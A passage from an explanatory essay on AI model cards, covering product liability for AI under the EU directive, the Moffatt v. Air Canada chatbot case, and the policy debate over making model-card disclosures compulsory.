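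The robot firm can't avoid liability by printing "do not use near glass" in its manual, because most homes have glass in them and that use is easily foreseeable. The directive's recitals state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so an "as is" clause in a licence doesn't bind someone who has never seen it.

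The directive also weakens one argument for keeping bad results off the card. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. A failed test in the provider's files may therefore reach the court anyway, and it would look worse there if the card had left it out. The provider also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, even if the card was accurate on the day of sale.

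The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it doesn't help the retailer with a wrongly promised refund. Contract and consumer law apply instead. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages because its website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the site gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known to trust that page over the chatbot. A Canadian small-claims decision doesn't bind European courts, but a retailer would be unwise to expect better treatment if its assistant misstates the refund period.

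The retailer may then try to recover its loss from the model's provider, and the card can matter a great deal to that claim. If the card reported 81% accuracy in Polish and advised staff checks, the retailer knew the risk and accepted it. If the provider had instead advertised reliable support in Polish and withheld that result, the retailer could argue that the provider had misled it. Even then, standard terms often cap what the provider would owe, so the retailer should read them alongside the card.

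American product liability law varies by state, but in many states a maker can be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable risk. A warning there generally doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. Courts are still working out when AI software counts as a product.

### The argument over compulsory cards

The best argument for a legal duty is that it would reduce the commercial disadvantage of being candid. A rival can ignore a voluntary template, but a law could make it publish its test results for Polish or admit that it has none. The Open Data Institute gave three rounds of feedback on the transparency chapter of the EU code. Its *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* calls regulation that improves model documentation hugely important, and the institute would like other countries to follow.

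Compulsory cards can also save work overall. Suppose 400 hospitals buy the same sepsis alert and each spends 100 hours finding out which patients it suits. That is 40,000 hours in total, much of it spent on questions the developer could have answered once. With a card, each hospital would still need to test the alert on its own patients, but it would know what to test first.

Opponents object to the cost of model cards. The $1.55 billion in the title of Pennic's article is the projected saving from the whole health-software rule, which removed 14 criteria and revised seven, so it isn't the cost of the model card alone. The cost of a card depends on what it must include. Copying a version name into a field takes seconds, while a proper test in four languages may take weeks. The burden is heaviest for small firms, which is partly why the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplified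 documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies.

The objection that cards aren't useful is harder to answer. There is little good evidence that customers choose better when they have a card, and the health office could fairly say that nobody had demonstrated a benefit to patients. But the office abolished the requirement after less than two years, a short time to change how hospitals buy software, let alone measure the effect on patients. It would have been cheaper to fund a study of a few dozen hospitals and then keep the attributes their staff used.

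Box-ticking is also a danger. Even without a law, developers on Hugging Face mostly filled their risk sections with copied paragraphs. A legal duty to write something about limitations would produce more such paragraphs unless it also specified what an acceptable answer contains. California's entry for intended uses doesn't specify this. A narrower duty would work better. For each use it advertises, a provider would have to name the snapshot it tested and give the result, or state that it ran no test. A regulator could check that without judging the quality of the writing, and a provider could reduce the work by advertising fewer uses.

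When a disclosure rule is removed, customers still need the information and have to get it themselves. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) argues that the American change lowers developers' compliance costs but forces health systems to develop their own ways of vetting clinical AI. A large hospital group can do this, and it can also write the 31 attributes into its contracts and refuse to buy without them, but a rural clinic with no data scientist can do neither. The clinic could still ask the developer, who has probably filled in the list once already, for the latest copy before signing.
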